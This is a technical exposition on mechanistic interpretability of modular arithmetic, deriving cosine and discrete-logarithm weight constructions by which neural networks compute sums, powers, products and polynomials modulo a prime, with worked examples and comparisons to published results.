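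Wang and colleagues state the proposition for x + y, but their proof also uses only the angles for a fixed pair of inputs, so the same substitution works. The cosine weights therefore compute any sum of two univariate functions modulo an odd prime, given ReLU units and enough width.

These weights don't work with every activation function. Shifting both α and β by half a circle changes the sign of cos A + cos B but not the output weight, whose phase moves by a full circle. If the activation function is odd, meaning that it changes sign with its input, as x³ and tanh do, the contributions from the original and shifted phases cancel, so the average is zero. He and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a network with ReLU and then swapped the activation function. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x² and x⁴ but fell to 3.6% with x³, which is about what guessing gives for p = 23.

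Networks with tanh can still learn x + y. Swaroop trained some to 99.6% accuracy on unseen pairs, but accuracy fell to 0.8% when he replaced their weights with pure cosines. The output phase in these networks was either α + β or half a circle away from it, so they must combine their waves differently.

Even for ReLU networks, findings differ on how closely trained weights follow cosines. He et al. found that cosines fitted the weights of their ReLU networks almost perfectly. In Swaroop's ReLU networks, the input weights were closer to square waves, which jump between one positive and one negative value, although the phases still obeyed the constraint. The two set-ups differ in modulus, width, training data and weight decay, and neither paper isolates the cause. With 128 hidden units and random phases, ReLU networks reached 79.7% accuracy with square-wave input weights and 74.8% with cosines.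 Cosines do better with squaring units.

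## 2023: powers of a sum and outer functions that are not invertible

Gromov's original formula works for an outer function h only if h is invertible, meaning that it sends different remainders to different results. Squaring is not invertible, and the formula gets only about half of the answers for (x + y)² right because it uses one square root where there are two. A small change to the output weights fixes this.

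### Renaming the outputs

In the network for g1(x) + g2(y), output q is largest when the sum equals q. For h(g1(x) + g2(y)), output q should be largest when h sends the sum to q. If h is invertible, exactly one sum does this, namely h⁻¹(q). Gromov therefore replaces q by h⁻¹(q) in the output weights:

c_k(q) = cos(2πk·h⁻¹(q)/p + γ_k).

The only wave without a random phase now contains g1(x) + g2(y) − h⁻¹(q), so it peaks where h(g1(x) + g2(y)) = q. The change only relabels the outputs, so the network's width and accuracy stay the same.

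In (x + y)³ modulo 23, the outer function is cubing, which permutes the 23 remainders, so each has exactly one cube root. The method for computing such roots in Notre Dame's course notes *MATH 13150* is to find a number n such that 3n leaves the remainder 1 on division by 22. Here n = 15 works because 45 = 2 · 22 + 1. By Fermat's little theorem, q⁴⁵ then equals q modulo 23, so the cube root of q is q¹⁵. For q = 2 this gives 16, and 16³ = 4,096 leaves the remainder 2. Output 2 therefore gets the weights that output 16 has in the network for x + y. For x = 9 and y = 7, the sum is 16 and the network outputs 2.

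### Half of the answers for (x + y)²

Modulo 97, the remainders z and −z have the same square. The 96 non-zero remainders therefore produce only 48 squares, each with two roots, and the other 48 non-zero remainders have no square root. Gromov's formula for (x + y)² uses a square root of q in the output weights, which can include only one of the two roots.

For example, 10 and 87 both square to 3. If the weights for output 3 use the root 10, this output peaks for pairs (x, y) that sum to 10. Pairs that sum to 87 also have the answer 3, but no output peaks for them, so noise determines which output is largest. If the weights used 87 instead, the network would fail on pairs that sum to 10.

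The network is thus right for 48 of the non-zero sums, and also for the sum 0, which is the only root of 0. Each of the 97 possible sums comes from 97 pairs, so the accuracy is

(48 + 1)/97 ≈ 50.5%.

On the remaining pairs, noise makes the correct output the largest about once in 97 cases, which adds roughly half a percentage point. Gromov reports about 51%. His rule of thumb is that the accuracy is 100% divided by the number of branches, meaning the number of values h⁻¹ could take. This rule gives 50% here because it ignores the sum 0.

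The same count gives the formula's accuracy for any outer function h if all sums are equally common. For each value that h can produce, the formula is correct for one of the sums that lead to it, so its accuracy is the number of different values of h divided by p. A function h chosen at random takes about 63% of the possible values, so the formula's accuracy would be about 63%.

No other choice of univariate parts lets (x + y)² be written with an invertible outer function. Suppose (x + y)² = h(g1(x) + g2(y)) with h invertible, and let F(z) = h⁻¹(z²), so that F(x + y) = g1(x) + g2(y). Increasing x by 1 changes the right side by an amount that does not depend on y. Since varying y can give x + y any value, F must change by the same amount c at every step. There are two steps from −1 to 1, and F(−1) = F(1) because the squares are equal, so 2c = 0. Hence c = 0 and F is constant. Since h⁻¹ sends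 different squares to different values, all squares would have to be equal, which is false.

### Which powers are invertible

Discrete logarithms give the number of m-th roots of a non-zero remainder. Let g be a primitive root and write a non-zero remainder z as g^r. Then z^m = g^(m·r), with the exponent taken modulo p − 1. If m and p − 1 have no common factor, multiplication by m permutes the exponents, so the power is invertible. Otherwise, let d be their greatest common divisor. The products m·r then reach only the multiples of d, each d times. Lecture notes from MIT use this argument to prove that a non-zero remainder has either no m-th root or exactly d of them.

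There are (p − 1)/d non-zero values with roots, and the value 0 has one root. A formula that uses a single root of each therefore has an accuracy of ((p − 1)/d + 1)/p, apart from lucky hits:

| Outer function | Roots of each attained non-zero value, p = 97 | Accuracy with one root, p = 97 | Roots of each attained non-zero value, p = 23 | Accuracy with one root, p = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 2 | 49/97 ≈ 51% | 2 | 12/23 ≈ 52% |
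| z³ | 3 | 33/97 ≈ 34% | 1 | 23/23 = 100% |
| z⁴ | 4 | 25/97 ≈ 26% | 2 | 12/23 ≈ 52% |

Squaring is never invertible modulo an odd prime p, because p − 1 is even. Cubing is invertible modulo some primes, including 23 and the modulus that Hwang and Park use, 113. For those primes, (x + y)³ is x + y with the outputs renamed, so an experiment on it adds little to one on x + y.

Cubing modulo 97 maps three different nonzero sums to the same answer, so it is not invertible, and (x + y)³ is a different task from x + y. The transformers trained by Furuta and colleagues learned both tasks from 30% of the table. This shows that a network can learn a task whose outer function is not invertible.

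### Adding up all the roots

The output weights do not have to choose between the roots. For any outer function h, let the weight from hidden unit k to output q be

c_k(q) = Σ cos(2πk·z/p + γ_k), summed over all z with h(z) = q.

If no z satisfies h(z) = q, the weight is zero. This formula is in neither Gromov's paper nor *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, but we can check it directly. Each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so adding output weights adds outputs. Output q of the new network is therefore the sum of the outputs of the old network for g1(x) + g2(y) over all z with h(z) = q. The old network has a single peak, at z = g1(x) + g2(y), so only the new output for h(g1(x) + g2(y)) includes this peak.

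A small case makes the difference visible. Take (x + y)² modulo 7 with x = 2 and y = 4, so that the sum is 6 and the answer is 36, which leaves the remainder 1. With the exactly cancelling phases and 18 hidden units, the old network has the value 9 at output 6 and −1.5 at each of the others. The table compares the two ways of choosing the output weights for the square:

| Output q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
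|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square roots of q | 0 | 1, 6 | 3, 4 | none | 2, 5 | none | none |
| Value with the smaller root only | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Value with all roots | −1.5 | 7.5 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

With only the smaller root, output 1 detects the sum 1 but not the sum 6. With both roots, output 1 has the largest value by a wide margin.

With random phases, the extra roots lower the signal-to-noise ratio. The noise at different outputs is nearly uncorrelated, so summing d outputs increases it by a factor of about √d, while the signal stays the same. To restore the ratio, the network needs about d times as many hidden units. By this estimate, (x + y)² modulo 97 should need about 256 units to match the accuracy that x + y reaches with 128, and (x + y)⁴ should need about 512.

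Exactly cancelling phases avoid this drawback because they leave no noise to add up. For p = 97, the same 288 hidden units that compute x + y also compute (x + y)², (x + y)³ and (x + y)⁴. One more unit with constant weights can make all the wrong outputs exactly zero, and the correct output is then 3p/2, or 145.5, for any h. So 289 squaring units are enough to represent any task of the additive form modulo 97 without error.

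The argument also works without squaring units, because it requires only that the outputs be linear in the output weights. If a ReLU network computes g1(x) + g2(y) with a single clear peak, adding its output weights in the same way gives a ReLU network for h(g1(x) + g2(y)). This network again needs more width if the phases are random.

In his overview, Gromov claims weights with 100% accuracy for all tasks of the form h(g1(x) + g2(y)), but his corollary requires h to be invertible. In 2024, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* still gave exact weights only for invertible h, although its hypothesis about which polynomials networks learn has no such condition. The restriction is unnecessary, because Gromov's broader claim holds when all roots are included.

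### Both roots in a trained network

Gromov's plots show that training finds both roots. He trained a network on (x + y)² with AdamW and plotted the value of an output unit over all pairs (x, y), next to the same plot for his formula. Pairs with a given sum modulo 97 lie on two line segments. The plot for his formula has two bright lines, which belong to one root, while the plot for the trained network has four, two for each root. For output 3, whose roots are 10 and 87, the four lines would be x + y = 10 and x + y = 107 for the first root, and x + y = 87 and x + y = 184 for the second.

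He also found that the trained network's hidden units respond to the inputs like those of a network for x + y. The hidden layer represents the sum, and only the output weights do the squaring. Hwang and Park describe the same order of steps in their summary of how transformers could compute (x + y)^α. The inputs lie on a circle, as for x + y, and the power is applied after the addition. They don't require the power to be invertible, but they also don't say how the output weights would compute it.

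Linear regression explains why training with the mean squared error should add up the output weights for the roots. If the hidden layer is fixed and already works for x + y, finding the best output weights is an ordinary linear regression, whose solution depends linearly on the targets. In the task (x + y)², the target for output 3 is 1 if the sum is 10 or 87 and 0 otherwise, which is the target for output 10 plus the target for output 87 in the task x + y. The best weights for output 3 are therefore the sum of the best weights for those two outputs. In real training the hidden layer changes at the same time, so this doesn't prove that a network will reach these weights, but it fits the four lines in Gromov's plot.

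Using one root instead of all of them lowers accuracy more for higher powers. For (2x + 3y)⁴ modulo 97, a formula with a single root would be about 26% accurate, while the trained networks in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* got every unseen pair right.

For even powers, adding the roots also changes the shape of the output weights. If z is a root of q, so is −z, and the two cosines combine to

cos(2πk·z/p + γ_k) + cos(−2πk·z/p + γ_k) = 2·cos γ_k·cos(2πk·z/p).

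The phase γ_k now sets only the wave's height and no longer shifts it sideways. Odd powers have no such pairs of roots, because (−z)^m = −z^m when m is odd. Furuta and colleagues report that the features their transformers learn for powers of a sum depend on whether the exponent is even or odd. The pairing of roots could be one cause, though a transformer's weights need not follow this formula.

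## June 2024: products solved by adding discrete logarithms

The weights described so far cover every task of the additive form, but the product xy does not have that form. In 2023, Gromov found that his two-layer network could learn xy and other products of univariate functions. He plotted the activations of a network trained on xy but had no formula for its weights.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* supplied the formula for products in June 2024. Gromov's weights for addition work for any whole-number modulus, so one can use them with modulus p − 1, taking the discrete logarithms of x and y as the one-variable functions. This covers every remainder except 0, which has no discrete logarithm.

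### Cosines with period p − 1

Take the task x^m·y^n, where m and n are fixed exponents, and write log for the discrete logarithm to some primitive root. For non-zero x, y and q, the weights of hidden unit k are

a_k(x) = cos(2πk·m·log x/(p − 1) + α_k),

b_k(y) = cos(2πk·n·log y/(p − 1) + β_k),

c_k(q) = cos(2πk·log q/(p − 1) + γ_k),

with random phases α_k and β_k and the same constraint as for addition, γ_k = α_k + β_k. A hidden unit of this kind is a discrete-log Fourier feature. An additive Fourier feature, by contrast, follows a cosine in the number itself, with period p.

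Squaring and multiplying out gives the same nine waves as before. The wave without a random phase now contains m·log x + n·log y − log q, which is a multiple of p − 1 exactly when q = x^m·y^n. The ratio of signal to noise doesn't depend on the period, so the widths estimated for sums also apply to products.

Any primitive root works. Switching to another multiplies all logarithms by a fixed number that has no factor in common with p − 1, which only reorders the frequencies.

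One difference from addition is that the period p − 1 is even, so some non-zero frequencies give several remainders the same angle, which cannot happen with a prime period. In the extreme case, k = (p − 1)/2, the wave only alternates between two opposite values. It separates even logarithms from odd ones, and therefore squares from non-squares. The logarithm of −1 is (p − 1)/2, so a wave with an even frequency has the same value at q and −q. A network that uses only a few frequencies therefore needs at least one odd frequency to tell an answer from its negative.

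### A separate hidden unit for zero

The product xy is 0 whenever x or y is 0, which happens for 2p − 1 pairs. For p = 97, that is 193 of the 9,409 pairs, about 2% of the table.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* reserves one hidden unit for them. This unit has weight 1 for x = 0, weight 1 for y = 0 and weight 0 for all other inputs. It is connected only to output 0, also with weight 1. The cosine units have weight 0 for a zero input and no connection to output 0. There are three cases:

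- If neither input is 0, the extra unit gives 0, and the cosine units pick out the correct output as described above.
- If exactly one input is 0, the extra unit gives (1 + 0)² = 1, so output 0 is 1. Each cosine unit still receives the other input, but every wave it produces has a random phase. The other outputs therefore contain only noise.
- If both inputs are 0, the cosine units give exactly 0 and the extra unit gives (1 + 1)² = 4.

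The paper's appendix also gives the value 1 for the last case, but the formula gives 4. Output 0 is still the largest, so the answer is correct, and an error in one pair out of 9,409 hardly affects the loss. A single squaring unit cannot give 0 in the first case and 1 in both the second and the third, whatever its weights. Two units can do this if the second has weight 1 for x = 0 and −1 for y = 0, because a quarter of the first unit plus three quarters of the second is then 1 whenever at least one input is 0.

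The extra unit also makes the size of the other weights matter. Every cosine needs a common factor to bring the correct output to 1 for non-zero inputs. The main text of *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives this factor as (2/(N − 1))^(−1/3), where N is the number of hidden units including the extra one, but the exponent should be +1/3. Each contribution to an output is a product of three weights, so the three factors combine to 2/(N − 1), which is what the paper's appendix uses. Multiplying this by the signal of (N − 1)/2 from the N − 1 cosine units gives 1.

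The wrong exponent would be harmless for sums, because it would scale every output by the same factor and so wouldn't change which is largest. It would matter for products, because the extra unit isn't scaled by that factor. Suppose N = 500 and one input is 0. With the correct exponent, the noise at the wrong outputs has a typical size of 0.04, far below the value of 1 at output 0. With the exponent −1/3, the noise would be about 2,400. Modulo 97, the network would then give the wrong answer for practically all of the 192 input pairs with exactly one zero, and its accuracy would drop to about 98%.

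### Products of two univariate functions

As with sums, the first layer is only a lookup table, so the construction extends to g1(x)·g2(y) for any univariate g1 and g2. In the slot for x, we store the cosine with log g1(x) in place of m·log x. The roots of g1 and g2 now get the special treatment that the input 0 got before. At every x with g1(x) = 0, the cosine units have weight 0 and the extra unit has weight 1, and likewise for y and g2.

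One example is xy + x + y modulo 7, which equals (x + 1)(y + 1) − 1. The factor x + 1 is 0 at x = 6, so 6 is the input that needs special treatment. The input 0 is ordinary, since log(0 + 1) = 0. The outer function subtracts 1, so output q uses the weights for the product q + 1, and the extra unit is connected to output 6. For x = 6 and y = 2, the network correctly produces 6, because 12 + 6 + 2 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

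The number of inputs that need this treatment can depend on the prime. For example, x² + 1 has the roots 22 and 75 modulo 97 but no roots modulo 7, so a network for (x² + 1)(y² + 1) modulo 7 needs no extra unit.

Non-invertible outer functions work as they do for sums, except that output h(0) also gets the weight of the extra unit. This gives exact weights for every task of the multiplicative form. Sums of different products, such as x³ + xy, need more than one such network.

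The polynomial xy + y = (x + 1)·y also has this form, but the transformers of Furuta and colleagues needed 50% of the table for it and only 30% for xy + x + y, possibly because both inputs share one set of vectors, as with 2x + y. Both inputs to xy + x + y need the logarithm of the number plus 1, while xy + y needs the logarithm of x + 1 for the first input and the logarithm of y for the second.

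### x²y modulo 7, without noise

The paired hidden units that remove all noise for sums also work for products. Each pair contributes 4abc, which is 0 if one input is 0, so zeros no longer cause noise.

Each frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 − 1 needs three pairs of hidden units. Frequency (p − 1)/2 needs only one pair, at half strength, and one more pair, with constant weights for non-zero inputs, acts as frequency 0. Including the two units that detect zeros, the total is 3(p − 1) hidden units, or 288 for p = 97. These 288 units can represent any task of the multiplicative form modulo 97 without error.

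For p = 7, the network has 18 hidden units. If the task is x²y with x = 3 and y = 5, the base-3 logarithms are log x = 1 and log y = 5. The first layer stores cosines of 2·log x and of log y. The sum 2·log x + log y is 2·1 + 5 = 7, which is equivalent to 1 because the period is 6, and 1 is the logarithm of 3. Direct calculation also gives 3, since 3²·5 = 45 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

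The table shows what the units of each frequency add to the seven outputs:

| Output q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log q | none | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Frequency 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Frequency 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Frequency 2 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Frequency 3 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
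| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Frequency 2 is even, so it cannot separate the correct answer 3 from its negative, 4. Frequencies 1 and 3 do that.

### Periodic weights in a trained network

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* also compares the formula with a trained network. The network had 500 squaring units and grokked xy modulo 97 when trained on half of the multiplication table with strong weight decay and Adam, the training method on which AdamW is based.

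To look for discrete-log Fourier features, the paper drops each hidden unit's weight for 0 and lists the others in the order g⁰, g¹, g² and so on. If the unit follows the formula, this list is a pure cosine. A Fourier transform splits the list into frequencies, and the inverse participation ratio measures how concentrated the result is. The ratio is the sum of the squared energies of all frequencies, divided by the square of the total energy. (The paper defines it this way for addition, but prints a different norm and exponent for the first layer.) If we count k and p − 1 − k as the same frequency, a pure cosine gives 1, two equally strong frequencies give 1/2, and a list of 96 random numbers gives about 0.04.

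The average ratio over all hidden units rose steadily during training, and the final distribution showed clearly periodic units. This supports the formula's use of cosines. It doesn't test the phase constraint, because the ratio depends only on the strength of the waves. Among products, the paper reports this comparison only for xy.

### Why the same weights can look dense

Furuta and colleagues had found a different pattern in the same year. They applied the Fourier transform, in the natural order of the numbers, to the weights of transformers trained on xy. All frequencies were about equally strong and appeared mostly as cosines rather than sines, whereas for addition a few frequencies stood out. This could suggest that the network uses a more complicated method to multiply than to add.

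But a network with pure discrete-log Fourier features would produce the same picture. The Fourier transform measures how much of the additive frequency j a list of weights contains by comparing the list with waves in j·x. Multiplying x by j adds log j to its discrete logarithm, which only shifts a discrete-log wave sideways, so testing for frequency j is the same as testing a shifted copy for frequency 1. If the network contains the cosine and the sine of a discrete-log frequency equally strongly, the shift doesn't change their combined strength, and all additive frequencies from 1 to p − 1 are exactly equally strong.

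The preference for cosines may have a similar origin. Replacing x by −x leaves discrete-log waves with even frequencies unchanged, so they contain only additive cosines. It changes the sign of waves with odd frequencies, which therefore contain only sines. The preference would follow if even frequencies dominated in those transformers. This also fits their result for xy + x + y, where sines appeared as well, because the wave is then symmetric about −1 instead of 0 and contains both sines and cosines.

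Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, tested this on a trained network by computing both spectra. He trained a one-layer transformer with ReLU units on xy modulo 113 and left out zero, so the table had 112 rows and columns. The network saw 3,763 of the 12,544 pairs, or 30%. It had memorised them after about 500 passes through the data and generalised between passes 9,000 and 14,000. He then compared the two orders:

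| Measure | Natural order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the input vectors' spectrum | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies more than five times as strong as the median | 0 | 4 |
| Hidden units with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a unit's strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a single frequency dominates. The weights are the same in both columns, so the dense spectrum comes from the order in which one reads them.

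The four strong frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. The last is (p − 1)/2, which separates squares from non-squares. Only 47 is odd, so it is the only one of the four that can distinguish an answer from its negative.

For the natural order, Nguyen used waves with period 112, although additive Fourier features modulo 113 have period 113. This mismatch is unlikely to explain the flat spectrum, because a wave with period 113 would still show up as a narrow peak, at worst spread mainly over two neighbouring frequencies. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* had already reordered its weights by logarithm, although Nguyen writes that it analysed its networks in the natural order.

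The detailed results come from a single network. In follow-up runs with ten primes from 59 to 113, Nguyen found four to seven strong frequencies each time. With different random seeds for p = 113, he found the mechanism in about 80% of the runs. He doesn't describe what the other networks did, so they may have multiplied in another way.

### Comparisons with other orders

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, included random orders as a control, since a researcher who tries enough orders could eventually find one that looks regular. He trained 60 two-layer transformers on multiplication, 20 for each of the primes 59, 97 and 113. For each hidden unit, he averaged the activation over all pairs of non-zero inputs with the same product, which gives one number per product. He arranged these numbers in logarithmic, natural and random order and, for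 each order, measured how many units shared the same strongest frequency.

During training, the logarithmic reading reached a fixed threshold before the other two in all 60 networks. Part of this lead comes from the threshold, because even untrained networks score higher in logarithmic order. When each reading had to rise by the same amount above its own untrained level, the logarithmic one still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime. However, the timing does little to predict when a network will generalise, and Sivasankar withdrew an earlier version's claim that this kind of agreement causes generalisation.

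*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) uses addition as a further control for the effect of logarithmic order. For multiplication modulo 97, putting the inputs in logarithmic order gave the three leading directions of training the same main frequency, 29. The concentration at the main frequency rose by a factor of 2.7 on average and up to 5.9. For addition, the same reordering reduced the concentration to between 20 and 30% of its former value, so logarithmic order doesn't make every trained network look more regular.

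### The same order in kernel machines

Discrete logarithms also appear in systems without hidden units. In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues used kernel machines, which predict an answer from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. After each round of fitting, their method measures how strongly the predictions change with each pair of input entries and adjusts the similarity measure accordingly. With modulus 61, accuracy on unseen inputs stayed near zero for several rounds and then jumped to 100%, much like grokking.

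These reactions form a matrix, and one of its blocks has a row for each value of one input and a column for each value of the other. For addition and subtraction, this block had diagonal stripes. For multiplication and division, it had no recognisable pattern until its rows and columns were sorted by discrete logarithm, and then the same stripes appeared. Each entry in the sorted block depends only on the difference or the sum of the two logarithms. The row and column for 0 contain only zeros and are not moved. Mallinar and colleagues, who did this sorting, also found the same stripes in the first-layer weights of two-layer networks with 1,024 squaring units.

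Stripes are consistent with many mixtures of discrete-log frequencies, so they are weaker evidence for pure cosines than Nguyen's spectra. But Mallinar and colleagues also generated random striped matrices, arranged them by logarithm for multiplication, and used them to transform the inputs before training. Ordinary kernel machines, which cannot adjust their similarity measure, then learned multiplication too. Two-layer networks trained on 17.5% of the table reached 100% accuracy on the unseen pairs within several hundred passes when the inputs were transformed, but had not reached it after 3,000 passes with plain one-hot inputs.

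## June 2024: networks for any polynomial, built from multiplication and addition blocks

A polynomial such as 2x⁴y + x²y² + 3xy³ adds up different products, so neither the weights for sums nor the weights for products can compute it alone. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* therefore connects both kinds of network in series. For a polynomial with S terms,

c₁·x^a₁·y^b₁ + … + c_S·x^a_S·y^b_S,

the first stage consists of S blocks side by side. Each block is a two-layer network with discrete-log weights and computes one of the products x^a·y^b. The second stage is a single block that takes the S results as inputs, multiplies each by its coefficient and adds them up modulo p. The coefficients need no extra units, because the slot for the value v can store the cosine for c·v.

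A term in one variable doesn't need a product block. For x³, the adding block can take x itself as an input and store the cosine for x³ in the slot for x. So x³ + xy² + y needs only one product block, for xy². Both the early transformer and Gromov's network failed on this polynomial.

Every table can be written as a polynomial, so this construction covers every table in principle. But modulo 97, the polynomial for a table without any pattern has about 9,300 terms, while a network that stores all the answers needs only two squaring units per cell, or 18,818 in total. The construction is therefore useful only for polynomials with few terms.

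### A softmax between the blocks

The adding block needs one-hot vectors as inputs, because its first layer works as a lookup table only if all entries but one are zero. A product block with random phases and 500 hidden units outputs about 1 for the correct product and noise of typical size 0.09 everywhere else. Each unit in the adding block would then receive the right cosine, with a typical size of 0.71, plus a weighted sum of 96 small errors, with a typical size of 0.62. By a rough estimate for three terms, this would triple the noise in the final outputs, and a sizeable share of the answers would be wrong.

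To prevent this, the construction applies a softmax to the outputs of each product block. This function turns a list of numbers t₁, t₂, … into positive shares that add up to 1, where entry i gets the share

e^(β·t_i) / Σ_j e^(β·t_j).

The inverse temperature β controls how sharply the softmax concentrates on the largest entry. With β = 1, the softmax would give the correct entry of even a perfect one-hot vector with 97 entries a share of less than 3%, and each of the others about 1%. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* uses β ≈ 100. An output that is 0.1 below the largest then gets only 0.00005 times the largest output's share, and most wrong outputs are much further below, so the result is practically a one-hot vector.

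The softmax also handles the case x = y = 0, where a product block outputs 4 instead of 1. But if a product block's largest output is in the wrong place, the softmax can't correct it, and the adding block receives an almost perfect one-hot vector for the wrong number. With 500 hidden units, this practically never happens.

With exactly cancelling phases, the product blocks can output exact one-hot vectors, and the softmax becomes unnecessary.

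### Adding S numbers in one step

The adding block extends Gromov's weights from two inputs to S inputs. For input number s with the value n, and for output q, the weights of hidden unit k are

A·cos(2πk·c_s·n/p + ψ_s) and A·cos(2πk·q/p + ψ₁ + … + ψ_S).

Each hidden unit has its own random phases ψ₁, …, ψ_S, and its output phase is their sum. Each unit raises the sum of its input weights to the power S instead of squaring it. The factor A = (2^S/(N·S!))^(1/(S+1)), where N is the number of hidden units, makes the output for the correct answer equal 1.

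The power S is needed to bring all the inputs together. If we multiply out the S-th power of a sum of S cosines, we get S! times the product of all S cosines, plus terms in which at least one input is missing. With squaring units and three inputs, every term would lack at least one input. Multiplying the full product by the output cosine gives 2^S waves, and exactly one of them has no random phase:

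(S!/2^S)·cos(2πk·(c₁n₁ + … + c_S·n_S − q)/p).

For S = 2 its height is 1/2, as before. All the other waves are noise, and their number grows exponentially with S. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* uses this to explain why the required width also grows exponentially. A plot for p = 23 confirms this growth.

We can estimate the rate with the same calculation as for two terms. In the table, we take p = 97 and require correct answers on all 9,409 pairs (x, y). The last column is for phases that cancel exactly.

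| Terms S | Signal per unit | Noise per unit | Units needed, random phases | Units needed, exact cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | about 180 | 288 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.8 | about 1,100 | 768 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 19 | about 7,300 | 1,920 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 125 | about 49,000 | 4,608 |

With random phases, each additional term makes the block six to seven times as wide. With exact cancellation the width slightly more than doubles.

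For an odd modulus p, the last column uses the formula (S + 1)·2^(S−1)·(p − 1)/2 for the number of units, from *Sequential Group Composition* by Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026). For each frequency, they take S + 1 evenly spaced phases and, for each phase, 2^(S−1) units with different combinations of signs. The signs isolate the product of all S cosines, just as (a + b)² − (a − b)² isolates 4ab. They also point out that writing a product of S variables as a sum of S-th powers takes at least 2^(S−1) powers, so isolating the product exactly takes exponentially many units. This doesn't rule out a narrower network whose largest output is still the correct one.

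Marchetti and colleagues also trained 2,205 networks on sums of two to six terms, with moduli up to 22. The width needed for nearly perfect learning grew roughly as in their formula, though some narrower networks performed well with partial solutions. They call the formula a lower bound in the caption of their plot, but their derivation shows only that this width is sufficient.

Trained networks also learn weights like those in the S-term formula. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* trained a network with 5,000 hidden units on half of the table for a sum of four numbers modulo 11. The network showed grokking, and its weights became periodic. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, did the same with four numbers modulo 47 and 2,944 hidden units. After training, almost every unit used a single frequency, and the units were spread almost evenly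 over all 23 frequencies. Li and colleagues also prove that if the network is wide enough, every solution with the largest possible margin has such cosines, with an output phase equal to the sum of the input phases. Like the theorem for two inputs, this one relies on an unusual measure of weight size.

The exponential width comes from using powers as the activation function, and addition itself doesn't require it. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* proves that two hidden units are enough for any fixed number of terms if the activation function is a sine. For example, the first layer can add up the angles 2πn/p for all the inputs n. One unit computes the sine of the total, and the other computes its cosine, which is a shifted sine. Output q can combine these into the cosine of the difference between the total and 2πq/p. This cosine is largest for the correct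 answer, but for p = 97 it is only about 0.002 larger than for the neighbouring answers.

Squaring units can also avoid the exponential growth if the network adds the terms in pairs over several layers, as Marchetti and colleagues suggest. For four terms modulo 97, two blocks of 289 units add two terms each, and a third adds the two results. This takes 867 units in total, compared with 1,920 for adding all four terms at once with exact cancellation.

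### One input and six tests

As an example, take 2x⁴y + x²y² + 3xy³ modulo 23 with x = 3 and y = 5. The number 5 is a primitive root modulo 23, and to this base log 3 = 16 and log 5 = 1. The product blocks add logarithms modulo 22:

| Product | Sum of logarithms | Modulo 22 | Output of the block | Coefficient | Contribution modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴y | 4·16 + 1 = 65 | 21 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
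| x²y² | 2·16 + 2·1 = 34 | 12 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| xy³ | 16 + 3·1 = 19 | 19 | 7 | 3 | 21 |

After the softmax, the adding block receives three vectors that are practically one-hot, with their ones at positions 14, 18 and 7. Its hidden units look up the cosines for 2·14, 18 and 3·7, add them and cube the sum. The waves without random phases reinforce each other at output 21, because 2·14 leaves 5 modulo 23, and 5 + 18 + 21 = 44 leaves 21. Calculating the polynomial directly gives 2,160, which also leaves 21.

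*Grokking Modular Polynomials* tested the construction on three polynomials, each modulo 97 and modulo 23. The product blocks had 500 hidden units each and the adding block had 2,000, so the whole network had 3,500. All six networks gave the correct answer for every pair (x, y). Their mean squared errors over the full table were:

| Polynomial | Error modulo 97 | Error modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x⁴y + x²y² + 3xy³ | 0.007674 | 0.009758 |
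| x⁵y³ + 4x²y + 5x²y³ | 0.007660 | 0.009757 |
| 7x⁴y⁴ + 2x³y² + 4x²y⁵ | 0.007683 | 0.010201 |

Modulo 97, these errors are only about a quarter lower than the error of a network that always outputs zero. As with two terms, a network needs far fewer hidden units to give correct answers than to reach a low error.

The reported errors don't quite fit the formula with the stated value of A, which predicts an error of about 0.0127 for both moduli from the noise of 2,000 units. If we leave the factor 2^S/S! out of A, the correct output is 0.75 instead of 1, and the expected errors are 0.0078 modulo 97 and 0.0098 modulo 23. These values fit the reported errors well, so the tests probably used the smaller scale. The choice of scale doesn't affect which output is largest.

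### Fewer blocks after a change of variables

For some polynomials, there is a cheaper way than computing every product. For example, we can rewrite x² + xy + y² modulo 97 by completing the square. Half of 1 is 49, because 2 · 49 = 98, and therefore

x² + xy + y² = (x + 49y)² + 25y².

To check this, (x + 49y)² contains 98xy, which is xy, and 2,401y², which is 73y². Adding 25y² gives 98y², or y².

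With u = x + 49y, the task becomes u² + 25y², a sum of two univariate parts. Since u depends on both x and y, the lookup table in the first layer can't supply it. A first block has to compute u and pass it on as a one-hot vector. A second block then takes u and y and adds u² and 25y². For x = 3 and y = 5, the first block computes 3 + 245 = 248, which leaves the remainder 54. The second block adds 54² and 25·5², which leave the remainders 6 and 43, and gets 49. This matches the direct calculation, 9 + 15 + 25 = 49.

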